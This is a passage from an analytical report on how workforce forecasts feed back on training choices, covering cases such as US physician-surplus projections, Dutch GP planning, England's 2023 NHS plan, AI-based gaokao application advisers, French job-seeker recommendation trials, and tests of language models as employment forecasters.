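BLS had projected fast growth for software developers, so the official forecast was not what put students off. If predictions deterred them, those predictions came from technology executives and newspapers, and they never get the kind of evaluation BLS publishes for its own. Students could also see that companies were hiring fewer inexperienced programmers, and computing had grown for so long that a cobweb downturn would not have been surprising.

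Enrolment trends across subjects would help to separate these causes. If students were responding to the job market, enrolment should also fall in other subjects where graduate hiring has weakened, and recover when hiring does. If they were responding to predictions about AI, it should fall most in the subjects covered by those predictions, even where new graduates still find work easily. Either way, the supply of programmers would be affected only from around 2029, when the smaller classes graduate. By then, AI may have changed the demand for programmers far more than the fall in enrolment changes the supply.

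### Where feedback was large

Response strength is the reaction per worker of forecast surplus, and it allows the two medical cases to be compared. In anaesthesiology it was at most about 1 if the forecast caused the entire fall in training, and about 0.6 after allowing for the earlier trend. In emergency medicine it was between 0.01 and 0.12. The estimate based on the Chilean experiment was 0.17.

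Anaesthesiology had nearly all the conditions that make students react strongly to a forecast. The forecast covered one profession, came from that profession's own society, and reached a few thousand students who were all choosing in the same season. They could switch easily, because a medical student who gives up anaesthesiology can still become a radiologist, while a teenager who gives up nursing may have to give up a career in health care. The deans also repeated the warning in person. Because training took three or more years, several classes had chosen their specialties before the first small class reached the job market.

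Emergency medicine shared almost all of these features, and students reacted strongly there too, but supply changed little because other doctors wanted the posts that American MD students left. Anaesthesiology programmes also turned to foreign graduates in 1996, but recruited only enough to reach a total of about 800 entrants, so their classes shrank. A forecast can therefore greatly change who enters a profession while barely changing how many people do.

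For most occupations, ordinary mistakes account for more of the forecast error than feedback does, as the experiments on students' choices suggested. Few people became typists or oilfield labourers after reading BLS's projections, and employers could train newcomers quickly if too few applied.

No published study appears to estimate the overall share of forecast error due to feedback. Averaging these cases would overstate it, because they are well known for their dramatic reactions. The share would also vary with the kind of feedback. Reactions to pay and job prospects probably affect entry to most professions with long training, as they did in engineering, whether or not anyone publishes a forecast. Anaesthesiology was the only case in which reactions to the forecast itself had an effect comparable to the forecaster's own mistakes, and Abt's demand forecast would have been badly wrong even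 if every student had ignored it.

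## When governments set training places by forecast

A government that limits the number of training places can act on its forecasts whether or not students believe them. If it cuts medical school intake by a tenth, about a tenth fewer doctors qualify. Individual reactions to forecasts therefore matter less than they did in anaesthesiology, and the forecaster's mistakes matter more.

Officials estimate how many workers the country will have and how many it will need, then set the number of training places to close the gap. The students qualify years later, and in the meantime officials make a new forecast and change the number of places again. The Mediterranean Regional Project tried this for whole economies, but governments now do it mainly for health workers, because public money pays for much of their training and many of their jobs.

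### What a quota does to a forecast error

Suppose a country will be 1,000 doctors short, but the ministry forecasts a shortage of 3,000 and trains 3,000 extra doctors, creating a surplus of 2,000. If the ministry had only published the forecast, and students had reacted as weakly as the Chilean experiment suggests (a response strength of 0.17), about 510 more people would have become doctors and the country would have been 490 short.

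The fraction of the forecast gap that a ministry closes plays the same role as the strength of the response to a published forecast. Closing the whole forecast gap is better than doing nothing only if the forecast has the right sign and is less than twice the true gap. If the ministry closes half, a forecast with the right sign can be up to four times the true gap before acting on it does harm. However, even if the forecast is perfect, closing half leaves the other half for the next revision.

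Training delays can also mislead officials. American doctors spend three or four years in medical school and three to seven more in training posts, according to *Why Health Workforce Projections Are Worth Doing*, a paper from the Association of American Medical Colleges. Suppose a ministry needs 1,000 more doctors, training takes seven years, and officials raise the intake by 200 every year because the shortage looks no better. By the seventh year they will have admitted 5,600 additional students. They can avoid this only by counting the people already in training.

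### The American surplus forecasts

In the 1950s and 1960s, forecasts of a doctor shortage helped persuade the United States to expand its medical schools and admit more foreign doctors. The supply of doctors grew so much that by the late 1970s many experts predicted a surplus, according to *Physician Supply and Demand* (2006), a report by HRSA, the federal agency responsible for the health workforce.

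In 1976 the government set up the Graduate Medical Education National Advisory Committee (GMENAC) to estimate how many doctors the country would need by 2000. It reported in September 1980, though most authors date the report to 1981. The economist William Comanor objected at the time that the committee could have just forecast supply and demand and left the choices to policy makers. He thought its approach raised the question of how far central planning should replace individual choice in medical care.

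GMENAC estimated need, meaning the care people ought to receive, rather than demand, the care they would seek and pay for. Its experts judged how many people would have each condition, how many of them should see a doctor, how many visits and procedures they required, and how much work one doctor could do. Australian planners used a simple version of this method for radiation oncologists, who treat cancer with radiation:

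specialists needed = new cancer patients × share who should have radiotherapy ÷ 250

If one specialist treats 250 new patients a year, a country with 100,000 new patients, half of whom should have radiotherapy, needs 200 specialists. If the experts decide that 60 percent should have it, the country needs 240.

GMENAC forecast 536,000 doctors in 1990 and 643,000 in 2000, which it thought would be 70,000 and 145,000 too many. It recommended cutting medical school enrolment by 10 percent and restricting the entry of foreign graduates. Enrolment never fell by 10 percent, but it stopped growing. The number of students at MD-granting schools peaked at 67,327 in 1983–84 and then stayed near 66,000.

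Hospitals nevertheless kept adding training posts because Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older people, paid them for each trainee. The number of foreign-trained doctors in these posts rose from 12,433 in 1988 to 22,706 in 1993, according to *The Nation's Physician Workforce* (1996), a report by the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health.

Warnings of a surplus continued in 1994, when the researcher Jonathan Weiner used staffing at health maintenance organisations (HMOs), insurers that provide care through their own networks of doctors, to forecast a surplus of 165,000 doctors by 2000. The Institute of Medicine's committee could not agree that the country already had a surplus, but it agreed that the number of new doctors was cause for concern and recommended that Medicare limit the training posts it paid for. Congress did so in the Balanced Budget Act of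 1997, which generally capped each hospital's funded posts at their 1996 level.

Seven years later, a draft report for the Council on Graduate Medical Education projected a shortage of about 85,000 doctors by 2020. The council, a federal advisory body, had long warned of too many specialists. The report recommended 3,000 more training posts a year and 15 percent more medical students. The medical schools' association supported an expansion of about that size, but Congress made its first large addition to the capped posts only in December 2020, 23 years after setting the cap, when it funded 1,000 more. The cap limited only federal funding, so hospitals could still add some posts without it.

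### Which half of the forecast was weaker

Green, Dodoo and colleagues (2004), in *The Physician Workforce of the United States*, checked the supply half of three forecasts for 2000, counting doctors as each forecaster had:

| Forecaster | Projected doctors | Actual doctors | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMENAC, 1981 | 643,000 | 674,000 | −5% |
| American Medical Association, 1988 | 633,000 | 654,000 | −3% |
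| Council on Graduate Medical Education, 1994 | 550,000 | 574,000 | −4% |

An error of 5 percent after about twenty years is small by the standards of workforce forecasting.

GMENAC's estimate of need was much worse than its estimate of supply. It forecast a supply of 643,000 doctors and a surplus of 145,000, which implies a need for 498,000. The country had 674,000 doctors in 2000, so the surplus would have been 176,000 if GMENAC had been right about need. But as 2000 approached, the workforce researcher Richard Cooper observed that few doctors were unemployed, according to California Healthline's *PHYSICIAN SURPLUS*. Cooper had predicted a surplus of 31,000. If he was right, the country needed about 643,000 doctors, and GMENAC had underestimated the need by 145,000, nearly five times its error on supply. The comparison is rough because the two forecasters counted doctors differently.

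Low unemployment does not prove that patients needed all these doctors, since doctors with time to spare may recommend more visits and tests. That makes an estimate of need hard to refute, but its implications can still look implausible. The United States had 780,000 doctors in 2004, and GMENAC's standards implied that it needed about 561,000. That is a surplus of 218,000 in a year when federal advisers were projecting a shortage. The country also had 38,700 anaesthesiologists and had recently been short of them, yet the standards implied that 25,700 were enough.

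Green and colleagues point out that Weiner's result was strikingly similar to GMENAC's, although he used a different method. The agreement was only weak evidence for the two results, because both methods assumed that the country could manage with fewer doctors per person than it was using. Weiner had adjusted his figures for the age of HMO members and for care they sought elsewhere, but HRSA reports that some researchers thought such adjustments were too small. Patients also turned against the stricter forms of managed care, and those had been the main reason to expect less use of specialists.

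### General practitioners in the Netherlands

The Dutch government has consulted regularly updated projections on training places since 2000. A simulation model estimates how many doctors must start specialist training each year to balance supply and demand. The supply calculation for general practitioners (GPs) works like Parnes's. It needs only a few inputs and counts arrivals from abroad separately from trainees.

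Suppose a country has 10,000 GPs and 2,000 will leave over the next five years. If 250 arrive from abroad and 80 percent of them practise, they add 200. If 4,200 people complete training, 95 percent of them qualify and 85 percent of those practise, they add about 3,390. The country will then have about 11,590 GPs. If it needs 12,000, it must train about 500 more people over those five years, since about four in five trainees become practising GPs.

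Van Greuningen, Batenburg and Van der Velden (2013), in *The accuracy of general practitioner workforce projections*, tested this model on the past. They used old data to project the number of GPs in each year from 1998 to 2011, and compared the results with the actual numbers. They varied the horizon and the base period, which is the number of years of past data used to estimate how many GPs join and leave. The table shows the mean absolute percentage error for each combination:

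| Horizon | 5-year base period | 10-year base period | 15-year base period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.9% | 3.0% | 4.2% |
| 10 years | 4.9% | 7.0% | 9.1% |
| 15 years | 9.0% | 12.4% | 14.9% |

There were 8,801 GPs on average, so the errors ranged from 167 to 1,311 people, or from a third of one year's training intake to two and a half times that intake. In most years the model projected too few GPs. A longer base period made the projections worse because the older data came from a time when GPs retired earlier. The planners had used 15 years of data to smooth out fluctuations and had projected 10 or 15 years ahead. These settings were among the least accurate in the table.

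Even so, the ten-year errors are well below the 21 percent that American forecasters averaged for detailed occupations in the 1980s. The Dutch had an easier task because they were forecasting one licensed occupation in one national health system, and a register had recorded every GP since 1975. More than half of the GPs who would be working ten years later were already in practice. To remove the effect of past policy, Van Greuningen and colleagues also put the actual training intake into the model, so the test excluded errors in forecasting intake.

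The Dutch projections were no more accurate about supply than GMENAC's, which missed by 5 percent over a longer horizon. The advantage of the Dutch projections is that officials can correct them quickly. The ministry adjusts the intake of GP training, a three-year program that doctors enter after medical school. Changing the intake takes another year or two, so a revision affects the number of GPs after about five years, and the projection errors at that range are 2 to 4 percent. Belgium adjusts the intake of medical schools instead, so it waits much longer for the result.

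Correcting a shortage quickly requires much larger training classes. Suppose the country will be 370 GPs short in five years, a gap of about 4 percent. It needs about 460 more trainees, and only the next two classes will finish in time, so each would have to be almost 50 percent larger. Closing the same gap over ten years would require classes only about 13 percent larger. Van Greuningen and colleagues consider large yearly swings impractical for training institutions, and recommend frequent projections with long horizons.

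They could not test the demand side of the model because they lacked the data. Their study shows that planners can forecast how many GPs a country will have, but it does not show that the Dutch trained the right number.

### When workers can enter another way

A limit on training places is less effective if employers can recruit elsewhere, as American hospitals did. Belgium had the same problem. Roberfroid, Leonard and Stordeur (2009), in *Physician supply forecast*, report that Belgian projections allowed for about 700 new licences a year, 100 of them for doctors from abroad. The number of foreign doctors given permission to practise rose from 138 in 2005 to 430 in 2007.

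The enlargement of the European Union made it easier for Polish and Romanian doctors to move to Belgium. Roberfroid and colleagues think the Belgian limit on medical trainees also contributed to the increase in foreign doctors, because it left hospitals with fewer junior staff. The planners had not yet included this increase in their projections, so the quota may have helped to make the projections wrong, whether or not any student read them.

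### How rarely planners state uncertainty or check their models

Roberfroid and colleagues reviewed forecasts of doctor numbers published between 1997 and 2007. Few of the forecasters assessed uncertainty, and most assumed the country had the right number of doctors at the start. If there was already an unnoticed shortage, planning to keep the same ratio of doctors to patients would prolong it.

The choice of method can decide whether an estimate shows a surplus or a shortage. One group of American researchers estimated how many ear, nose and throat specialists the country needed in 1994, when it had 7,006. One method gave 6,611, which implies a surplus of about 400, and another gave 8,860, which implies a shortage of about 1,850. Roberfroid and colleagues also note that many forecasts for a specialty come from its own members, which may bias the interpretation.

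They then compared projected and actual numbers for three countries. A French projection from 1992 was off by 0.4 percent after two years, 2 percent after seven and 7 percent after twelve. An Australian one was about 3.5 percent too low after only two years, because doctors retired later than the modellers had expected. Retirement was also the main problem in the Dutch test.

More recent forecasters have not routinely made such checks. Of 40 health workforce studies published between 2010 and mid-2023, only eight compared the model's estimates with past data, and 13 tested how much the results depended on the assumptions. The median forecast horizon across the 40 studies was 15 years, long enough for an error in the leaving rate to cause a large error in the forecast.

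### England's 2023 workforce plan

In June 2023 NHS England, which ran the country's health service, published its Long Term Workforce Plan. The plan forecast that without action the service would be 260,000 to 360,000 staff short by 2036–37. It proposed to double medical school places to 15,000 a year by 2031–32 and nearly double training places for adult nurses. The medical places were a quota, but England had stopped limiting nursing places in 2017, so the nursing figure was a target that depended on enough people applying.

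NHS England assumed that each worker's output would rise by 1.5 to 2 percent a year, faster than it usually had in the past. If output grew one percentage point a year more slowly for 14 years, the service would need about 15 percent more staff. In a planned workforce of over two million, that is about 300,000 people, roughly as many as the forecast shortage.

The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, reviewed the model in 2024. It found significant weaknesses and considered some of the assumptions optimistic. It also pointed out that the number of fully qualified GPs would rise by only 4 percent by 2036–37, compared with 49 percent for hospital consultants, even though the plan was supposed to support more care outside hospitals.

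A new government's ten-year health plan, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Fit for the Future* (2025), then set out a smaller workforce for 2035 than the 2023 plan had projected. NHS England had intended to update its workforce plan about every two years, but PoliticsHome's *The NHS workforce debate is focused on the wrong questions* (2026), published in December, reported that the replacement was not expected until the new year.

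Meanwhile, newly qualified staff struggled to find work. In 2025 about 30,000 doctors, many of them trained abroad, applied for about 10,000 specialty training posts. In June 2026 England's chief nursing officer acknowledged that new midwives lacked jobs (Ford, 2026, *Lack of jobs for new midwives 'being worked on', says CNO*). The same month, *Hundreds of new nurses and midwives not offered NHS roles* (Harland, 2026) described a similar problem in Wales.

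According to the Royal College of Nursing's *Nurses ‘stacking shelves’ as graduates blocked* (2026), employers shut graduates out of a third of entry-level NHS jobs in July. The College is a trade union and has an interest in more posts, but the chief nursing officer's admission about midwives supports its general complaint.

The 2023 plan did not cause this glut, because nursing degrees take three years and most of those who qualified in the summer of 2026 had applied before NHS England published it. The title of the Royal College of Nursing's *Nursing students face unemployment despite NHS vacancies* (2026) points to a different problem. A hospital can have a vacancy it cannot afford to fill. A planner who sets training places by need will produce unemployed graduates unless someone also pays for the posts.

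In September 2026 the College published a report on the large swings in the number of new nurses in England over recent decades. According to a notice in an NHS library's news digest (TRFT Library and Knowledge Service, *From Boom to Bust*, 2026), the report also identifies weaknesses in national planning. The first students who could have read the 2023 plan before applying enrolled in 2024 and will begin looking for work in 2027.

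## What AI career and study advisers do now

Quotas limit how many people can study a subject, but applicants still choose which places to apply for. AI tools now advise millions of them. The largest example is China. Xinhua's *AI supports China's gaokao season, but comes with caveats* (2026) reports that 12.9 million people registered for that year's gaokao, the national college entrance exam. Candidates learn their scores in late June and then submit a ranked list of the universities and subjects they want.

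### Who runs the tools in China

Chinese families have usually asked teachers and relatives for advice on college applications, or paid a consultant thousands or even tens of thousands of yuan. In 2026 they could also use several free AI services. *AI plays growing role in college applications after gaokao* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, lists services from Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, all launched or extended around 10 June.

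The education ministry runs its own service, whose name means "Sunshine Application". The ministry opened it in June 2024 and upgraded it two years later. Only the current year's candidates can use it, after an identity check. A chatbot answers their questions about admission rules at any hour. Candidates still have to apply through their province's official system, and 内蒙古新闻网's *阳光志愿”系统改版升级助力考生科学填报* (2026), a report from a regional news site, repeats the warning that the service's results are for reference only. The ministry also wants provinces to help schools in poorer counties use the service, according to 北京日报's *高考志愿填报官方免费工具升级！AI助手24小时随问随答* (2026).

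Estimates of how many people use such tools come mainly from market research. Zhang cites iiMedia Research, a commercial firm, which expected more than 92 million users in 2026, or seven for every candidate. All the candidates and two parents each would total only about 39 million people, so the estimate must include other relatives and younger pupils, or count people once for each app they use. The firm also reported that 78.4 percent of candidates had used AI to search for universities or draw up a plan. That would be about 10 million people, and it is a more useful measure of how many applicants the tools reach. Zhang does not say how the firm collected either figure.

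Xinhua cites media reports that Baidu's application assistant had more than 10 million users on 25 June 2025 alone, though these would include parents.

### From a score to a list of universities

The companies' tools take a candidate's score, rank within the province, examination subjects and personal preferences, and return a list of universities and subjects. Rank is more useful than the score because the examination's difficulty changes from year to year, and universities fill their places from the top of the ranking down.

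The ministry's admissions platform explained the procedure in an answer reprinted on a newspaper page headed *今年，这些学校宣布扩招* (2026). A computer sorts the candidates by score. Starting with the highest, it searches each candidate's list in order for the first university that will take that score and still has a place. Missing the cut-off at one university does not hurt a candidate's chances at the next.

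A tool can therefore estimate a candidate's chances by comparing their rank with the lowest rank each programme admitted in earlier years. Suppose a candidate is 20,000th in her province:

| Programme | Lowest rank admitted, 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Likely label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14,500 | 15,800 | 15,100 | Reach |
| B | 19,200 | 21,400 | 20,600 | Steady |
| C | 31,000 | 28,500 | 29,700 | Safe |

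She would have missed programme A in all three years, entered B in two and entered C in all three. She should list them in the order A, B, C. If she put C first, the computer would place her there without checking whether she qualified for B.

Candidates in Guizhou province can list up to 96 choices. Based on its analysis of three years of admissions, a Guizhou newspaper suggested making the first 30 percent "reach" choices, the next 50 percent "steady" and the last 20 percent "safe" (*学生体质强健计划将深入实施*, 2026).

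Past cut-offs are only a rough guide to a candidate's chances of admission. In 2026 Southeast University added 600 places and Xi'an Jiaotong University 360, so candidates with somewhat lower ranks than before could expect to get in. A tool that relied only on earlier years would have made both universities look harder to enter than they were. Cut-offs also depend on which programmes other candidates list, and they may be using the same tools.

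According to 北京青年报's *高考志愿填报官方工具升级上线* (2026), candidates using the ministry's service filter the options themselves by past admission results, student satisfaction, graduates' destinations and career development, in any combination. The service therefore does not have to produce a single ranking. Its chatbot can also propose filters based on a candidate's province, subjects and score. Xinhua reports what users enter into the commercial tools, but not how the tools weigh it.

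### What the tools show about jobs

Predicting admission is much easier than predicting a career, because the tool has a full record of recent cut-offs and its makers find out within weeks whether its predictions were right. For careers, the ministry's service offers 21 tests of interests and abilities. It also shows which industries and jobs graduates entered, how they rated their courses, and an index of their pay.

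Those figures describe people who have already graduated, while someone who began a four-year degree in autumn 2026 will look for work in 2030. The figures can still correct mistaken beliefs about pay, but showing the same current figures to many more students could strengthen the cobweb cycle.

Candidates' priorities also affect how much such figures influence their choice of subject. In iiMedia's (艾媒咨询) report on the 2026 season, 53.4 percent of candidates put the university first and would accept a different subject there. For them, how the university assigns subjects may matter more than any occupational forecast.

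The tools seem most valuable to families with little other advice. *How AI is changing the way China's students select a university degree* (He, 2026) describes Zhang Qi, a ride-hailing driver in Guangzhou who could not afford a consultant and used several chatbots instead. His family had known only about universities near home, and the chatbots showed them which universities across the country would accept his son's score.

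Liu Dingding, a technology commentator, told the Global Times that the tools sometimes invent subjects or programmes. A student in Tianjin told Xinhua that she would use AI to find universities that matched her rank, but would trust her teachers and parents if they disagreed with it.

### Advisers outside China

Many people also take these questions to general chatbots, where conversations about careers are hard to count because they are mixed in with conversations about everything else. *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs* (Osborn, Valecha and colleagues, 2025) treats the use of language models for career advice as a growing concern but does not estimate how many people ask for it.

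Public employment services, which help unemployed people find work, have used automated recommendations for longer. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026) reports two field experiments with the French service. In March 2022 the researchers invited 102,314 job seekers in one region to receive job recommendations by email, and 18,947 agreed. In June 2023 they invited 150,000, and 30,973 agreed. About a fifth of those invited agreed each time, far below the share of Chinese candidates said to use AI.

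The experiments compared ways of choosing which jobs to recommend. The score the French service was using at the time found no suitable vacancy for 15.4 percent of job seekers and fewer than ten for 49 percent. The researchers' version of the score always produced ten. The 2022 experiment had no group without recommendations, so it could show which method worked better, but not whether any method was better than sending nothing.

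### Do language models forecast jobs better than older methods?

A chatbot that quotes an official projection is as accurate as the agency that made it. The more interesting case is a model that makes its own forecast. Osborn and colleagues published a test of this in October 2025, using two sources of data:

- An index of job advertisements on the website Indeed, covering 55 sectors of the American economy. The models saw figures for 2020 to 2023 and forecast 2024 and 2025, either by year or by quarter.
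- Estimates of AI-related jobs in ten sectors from the World Economic Forum, which draws on a survey of more than 1,000 employers. The models forecast either 2023–24 or 2020–24 from earlier years.

They tested GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. Each model answered under three kinds of instruction. It either continued the series directly, predicted growth factors, or first listed events that might affect hiring and then made a forecast. The naive model was a moving average, the mean of the three most recent observations. The table gives the average squared error, so lower is better:

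| Test | Moving average | Best language model |
|---|---|---|
| Job advertisements by year, 2024–25 | 1,525 | 656 |
| Job advertisements by quarter, 2024–25 | 526 | 1,206 |
| AI-related jobs, 2023–24 | 2,572 | 1,650 |
| AI-related jobs, 2020–24 | 1,537 | 773 |

The best language model won three of the four tests but clearly lost the quarterly one. In that test it typically missed by about 35 points, on an index that stood at 100 in February 2020, while the moving average missed by about 23 (both figures are square roots of the squared errors). Osborn and colleagues concluded that a simple average remains strong at short horizons because job advertisements change little from one quarter to the next.

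This makes the language models' win on yearly data less impressive. Both tests covered the same sectors and the same two years. The quarterly average used data from only the previous nine months, but the yearly average used data from the previous three years, going back to the hiring boom after the pandemic. The yearly average probably lost because its data were old. A forecast that postings would stay at their latest level would have been harder to beat. The table also favours the language models because it shows the best of nine combinations of model and instruction, which nobody could have picked in advance.

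The models' accuracy depended heavily on their instructions. When Osborn and colleagues asked for growth factors, some forecasts became extremely large, and GPT-4o-mini's average squared error on the quarterly data reached about 2 × 10²⁹. Telling the models to answer as a human resources manager, a policy researcher or another expert also changed their accuracy. On the quarterly data, the average error was twice as large for "AI researcher" as for a general economic analyst. A student asking a chatbot about a career cannot know which wording would produce the better forecast.

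These models are now old, and newer ones do better on related tasks. *HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models in October 2026 on 32 questions from six American household surveys, such as what a person would earn in two to ten years or whether an unemployed person would have a job next month. It compared their predictions with a no-change forecast and with XGBoost, a standard statistical method that combines many small decision trees.

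Compared with the no-change forecast, the best language model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, had a 12 percent smaller error on the numerical questions, and XGBoost had a 19 percent smaller error, although XGBoost had the advantage of training on each question separately. Across all 32 questions the two were close, with average ranks of 3.4 for XGBoost and 3.8 for Fable 5.1.

The strongest language models predicted too little change in people's working lives. About half of the unemployed people in one test were still unemployed a month later, but three leading models predicted this for 94 to 100 percent of them. The models also identified none of the people who stopped looking for work. A chatbot that gave job seekers such predictions would wrongly discourage many who were about to find work.

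The models erred in the opposite direction when predicting responses to a change in income. Asked how much of a permanent 10 percent rise in income they would spend or give away, survey respondents gave a median answer of 5 percent, while the models predicted 30 to 40 percent. A forecaster who used such a model might therefore also overestimate how strongly students react to a published shortage.

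Huang and colleagues further trained a small open model on about 100,000 survey records and averaged 16 of its answers. This cut its error on the ordinary numerical questions to 13 percent below that of the no-change forecast, slightly better than Fable 5.1's result. But its training had not included questions about how people respond to a new policy or a shock such as losing a job, and on those its error was 13 percent larger than that of a forecast of no response.

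None of this measures how well AI predicts the number of nurses or programmers in 2036. Huang and colleagues tested predictions about individuals, and Osborn and colleagues looked no more than five years ahead. There is no evidence yet that language models forecast employment by occupation over ten years better than official agencies do, and the agencies' forecasts barely beat simple rules.

### Why a ten-year forecast takes ten years to score

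Nobody can score a forecast for 2036 until that year's employment figures are available. The wait is still worthwhile for BLS, because its method changes slowly and the errors in an old edition are evidence of how accurate the new one will be. AI companies replace their models much faster. Between late May and late July 2026, Anthropic released three of the models that Huang and colleagues tested. Hardly anybody will still be using those models when their ten-year forecasts can be scored.

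The usual shortcut is a backtest. The evaluator gives a model only the data available at some past date and asks it to forecast what happened next. This works for the formulas that agencies use, because a formula contains no information about later years unless someone puts it there. A language model's training data, however, covers those years. If an evaluator asks a current model to forecast, as if it were 2016, whether hospitals would need fewer radiologists ten years later, its training data may already show that demand grew and that Geoffrey Hinton's advice was wrong. Telling the model to ignore what happened after 2016 does not guarantee that it will.

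In Osborn and colleagues' tests on AI-related jobs, the models did better on the five-year forecast than on the two-year one, although longer forecasts are normally harder. The researchers attributed this to leakage, because most of the five-year period fell before the models' training data ended in late 2023.

Evaluators can avoid leakage by testing a model only on events after its training ended. Huang and colleagues set aside survey answers released after 16 February 2026 and found no large drop in accuracy on them. They think individual households' answers were unlikely to appear in the training data. Occupational totals are more likely to appear there, because official tables, news articles and careers websites repeat them. Testing only on later events also limits the forecast horizon to the months since training ended. A model may predict next quarter's hiring well by following the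 trend, which is little evidence that it can predict which occupations will have changed direction in ten years.

Another solution is to train a model only on text written before a chosen date. That model could be tested fairly, but it would have learned from less text than the chatbots people use, so the chatbots might not do equally well.

### What recommendations did for French job seekers

Advice can also help people without being a good forecast, and whether it helps is easier to test. *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases* (Crépon, Frot and Gaillac, August 2026) reports on a large randomised trial with the French employment service. In October 2023 the service emailed a survey to 375,000 registered job seekers, and 52,465 of those who replied were actively looking for work and estimated their chances of finding it.

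Crépon and colleagues first divided them into two groups with a statistical model trained on earlier surveys, which predicted how far each person's expectations differed from reality. The difference was large in the control group, which received no recommendations:

| | Expected to find a job within three months | Did so |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimists | 15.8% | 18.8% |
| Optimists | 59.0% | 31.0% |

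The trial compared two messages. One suggested four occupations close to the one the person was looking for, two drawn from the occupations that similar job seekers had listed as interests and two from the jobs those job seekers had applied for. The other message, which went only to pessimists, encouraged them to search more and aim higher. It told them that half of job seekers spend at least ten hours a week searching, and it gave a typical wage target to those who had set theirs below it.

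A fifth of each group received neither message. The remaining pessimists were randomly offered one of the two, while the remaining optimists could only be offered occupations. Slightly more than a third of those offered a recommendation declined to see it. Crépon and colleagues kept them in the comparison, which keeps the groups comparable but makes the message's effect on those who read it look smaller.

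| Message | Recipients | Applications to advertised jobs | Found work within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other occupations | Optimists | up 11% | no clear change |
| Other occupations | Pessimists | no clear change | 42.5% instead of 40.7% |
| Search more, aim higher | Pessimists | no clear change | 42.9% instead of 40.7% |

The 11 percent figure applies to people who already used the service's website to apply for jobs. The advice led these optimists to send 21 percent more applications to the suggested occupations, but over the following year they were no more likely to find work than optimists who received no advice.

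Pessimists ignored the suggested occupations. Instead, those who used the website almost doubled the number of applications they sent directly to firms that had not advertised a job. They were slightly more likely to find work, though this result is marginally significant, and the jobs they found were somewhat less likely to be permanent.

The second message did more of what it was designed to do. Pessimists who received it searched for about 0.9 hours a week more, and the lowest wage they would accept rose by 1.9 percent. These two results come from a follow-up survey that only about a quarter of participants completed. Official records covering everybody show that about 22 more of every 1,000 pessimists found work within a year, with a margin of error from roughly 2 to 42. That range is too wide to show which of the two messages helped them more.

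People who had been searching for less than ten hours a week gained most, at 2.9 percentage points. Among those who had set a low wage target and then found work, the share earning more than that target rose by 5.3 points from 55.4 percent, though this difference was also only marginally significant.

Crépon and colleagues found little evidence that either message changed people's beliefs about the labour market. Among optimists, the suggestions worked only for those who already thought they had a reasonable chance in other occupations. This suggests the message reminded them of options they had been neglecting. If so, a more accurate forecast might not have changed the result much.

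The same information can also harm some of the people who receive it. Crépon and colleagues compare their French trial with a German one by Altmann and others that told job seekers about typical wages. Participants raised the lowest wage they would accept and took longer to find work. In the French trial, only pessimists with low targets saw the typical wage, because it might have discouraged people already aiming higher. Optimists did not receive the encouraging message, since they already overestimated their chances by 28 percentage points.

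A chatbot could in principle make the same distinction by asking a few questions first. But these trials tested short messages with fixed wording, while a chatbot can adapt its advice, answer objections and return to the subject weeks later. That might make its advice more persuasive, and so more damaging when wrong.

The French results also show that changing someone's applications may not change their job. An employer still has to choose the applicant, and the optimists' additional applications did not lead to more work. In China, a candidate's rank and list of choices largely determine their university place, so advice that changes the list can directly change what they study. This makes advice given to millions at once more consequential, and CNA's *After gaokao, experts warn against overreliance on AI for university applications* (2026) reports that Chinese education experts fear a surge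 of similar applications.

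## What limits AI steering of a whole population

A careers adviser who tells one pupil that the country will be short of physiotherapists helps that pupil and barely changes the shortage, but an AI system that tells a million pupils the same thing may turn the shortage into a surplus. The worked examples below use invented numbers, although researchers have tested parts of the argument on real forecasts and job seekers.

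### When most people follow one adviser

Response strength, the number of people deterred for each surplus worker in a forecast, depends on how many people listen. Roughly,

k = a × r

where a is the share of people who follow the adviser and r is their reaction, meaning the response strength if everybody followed. With a reaction of 2, k is 0.2 when 10 percent follow the adviser and 1.6 when 80 percent do.

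In the earlier example, an occupation would have 8,000 surplus workers if nobody published a forecast. Suppose an AI company measures the response when a quarter of students follow its adviser. It finds a strength of 0.5 and publishes a surplus of 5,333, which comes true at that strength. The table shows what the same forecast does at other levels of adoption:

| Share who follow | Response strength | Result of publishing 5,333 | Forecast that would come true |
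|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 | surplus of 6,933 | 6,667 |
| 25% | 0.5 | surplus of 5,333 | 5,333 |
| 50% | 1.0 | surplus of 2,667 | 4,000 |
| 80% | 1.6 | shortage of 533 | 3,077 |

If 80 percent of students follow the forecast, the forecast surplus becomes a shortage of about 530 workers, and some students have avoided an occupation that had jobs for them. Once more than half follow it, the response strength also passes 1, and the forecasts no longer settle if each outcome is published as the next forecast.

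The company might revise its estimate of the underlying surplus after each round but keep assuming a response strength of 0.5. Its forecasts would then be 5,333, 1,422, 4,290 and 2,187, and would eventually settle at 3,077. From then on the forecasts would come true, but the company would believe that the underlying surplus was 4,615 instead of 8,000. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such stable points to echo chambers, because the data a forecaster sees there never contradict the forecast. The company would notice its mistake only when adoption changed. If half the followers switched to other sources of advice, the same forecast of 3,077 would lead to a surplus of about 5,540.

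A reaction of 2 is high. If 40,000 people would normally enter the occupation, it means a forecast surplus of 8,000 would deter 16,000 of them if everybody used the adviser. The Chilean experiment on earnings information suggested a reaction of about 0.17, and at that level even universal use would cause little trouble. Personal advice may be more persuasive than a table of earnings. One group of French job seekers sent 21 percent more applications to occupations suggested in an automated message. A warning that deterred 21 percent of entrants in this example would mean a reaction of about 1, although changing a degree is a much bigger step than sending an application. With 80 percent adoption, repeated forecasts fail to settle only if the reaction is above 1.25. No published study appears to have measured the reaction to an AI adviser.

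Competition between advisers does not necessarily help. Three companies that split the 80 percent equally would each measure a response strength of about 0.53 and might think they were safely below 1. But if all three publish similar figures, students react as they would to one adviser with a strength of 1.6. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the term performative power for how far a company can steer people through its predictions. Companies that each have modest performative power can have a great deal together when their predictions agree.

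### Why a second opinion adds little

Similar forecasts also make similar mistakes. If N advisers each typically miss by σ, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ² × (1 + (N − 1) × ρ) ÷ N

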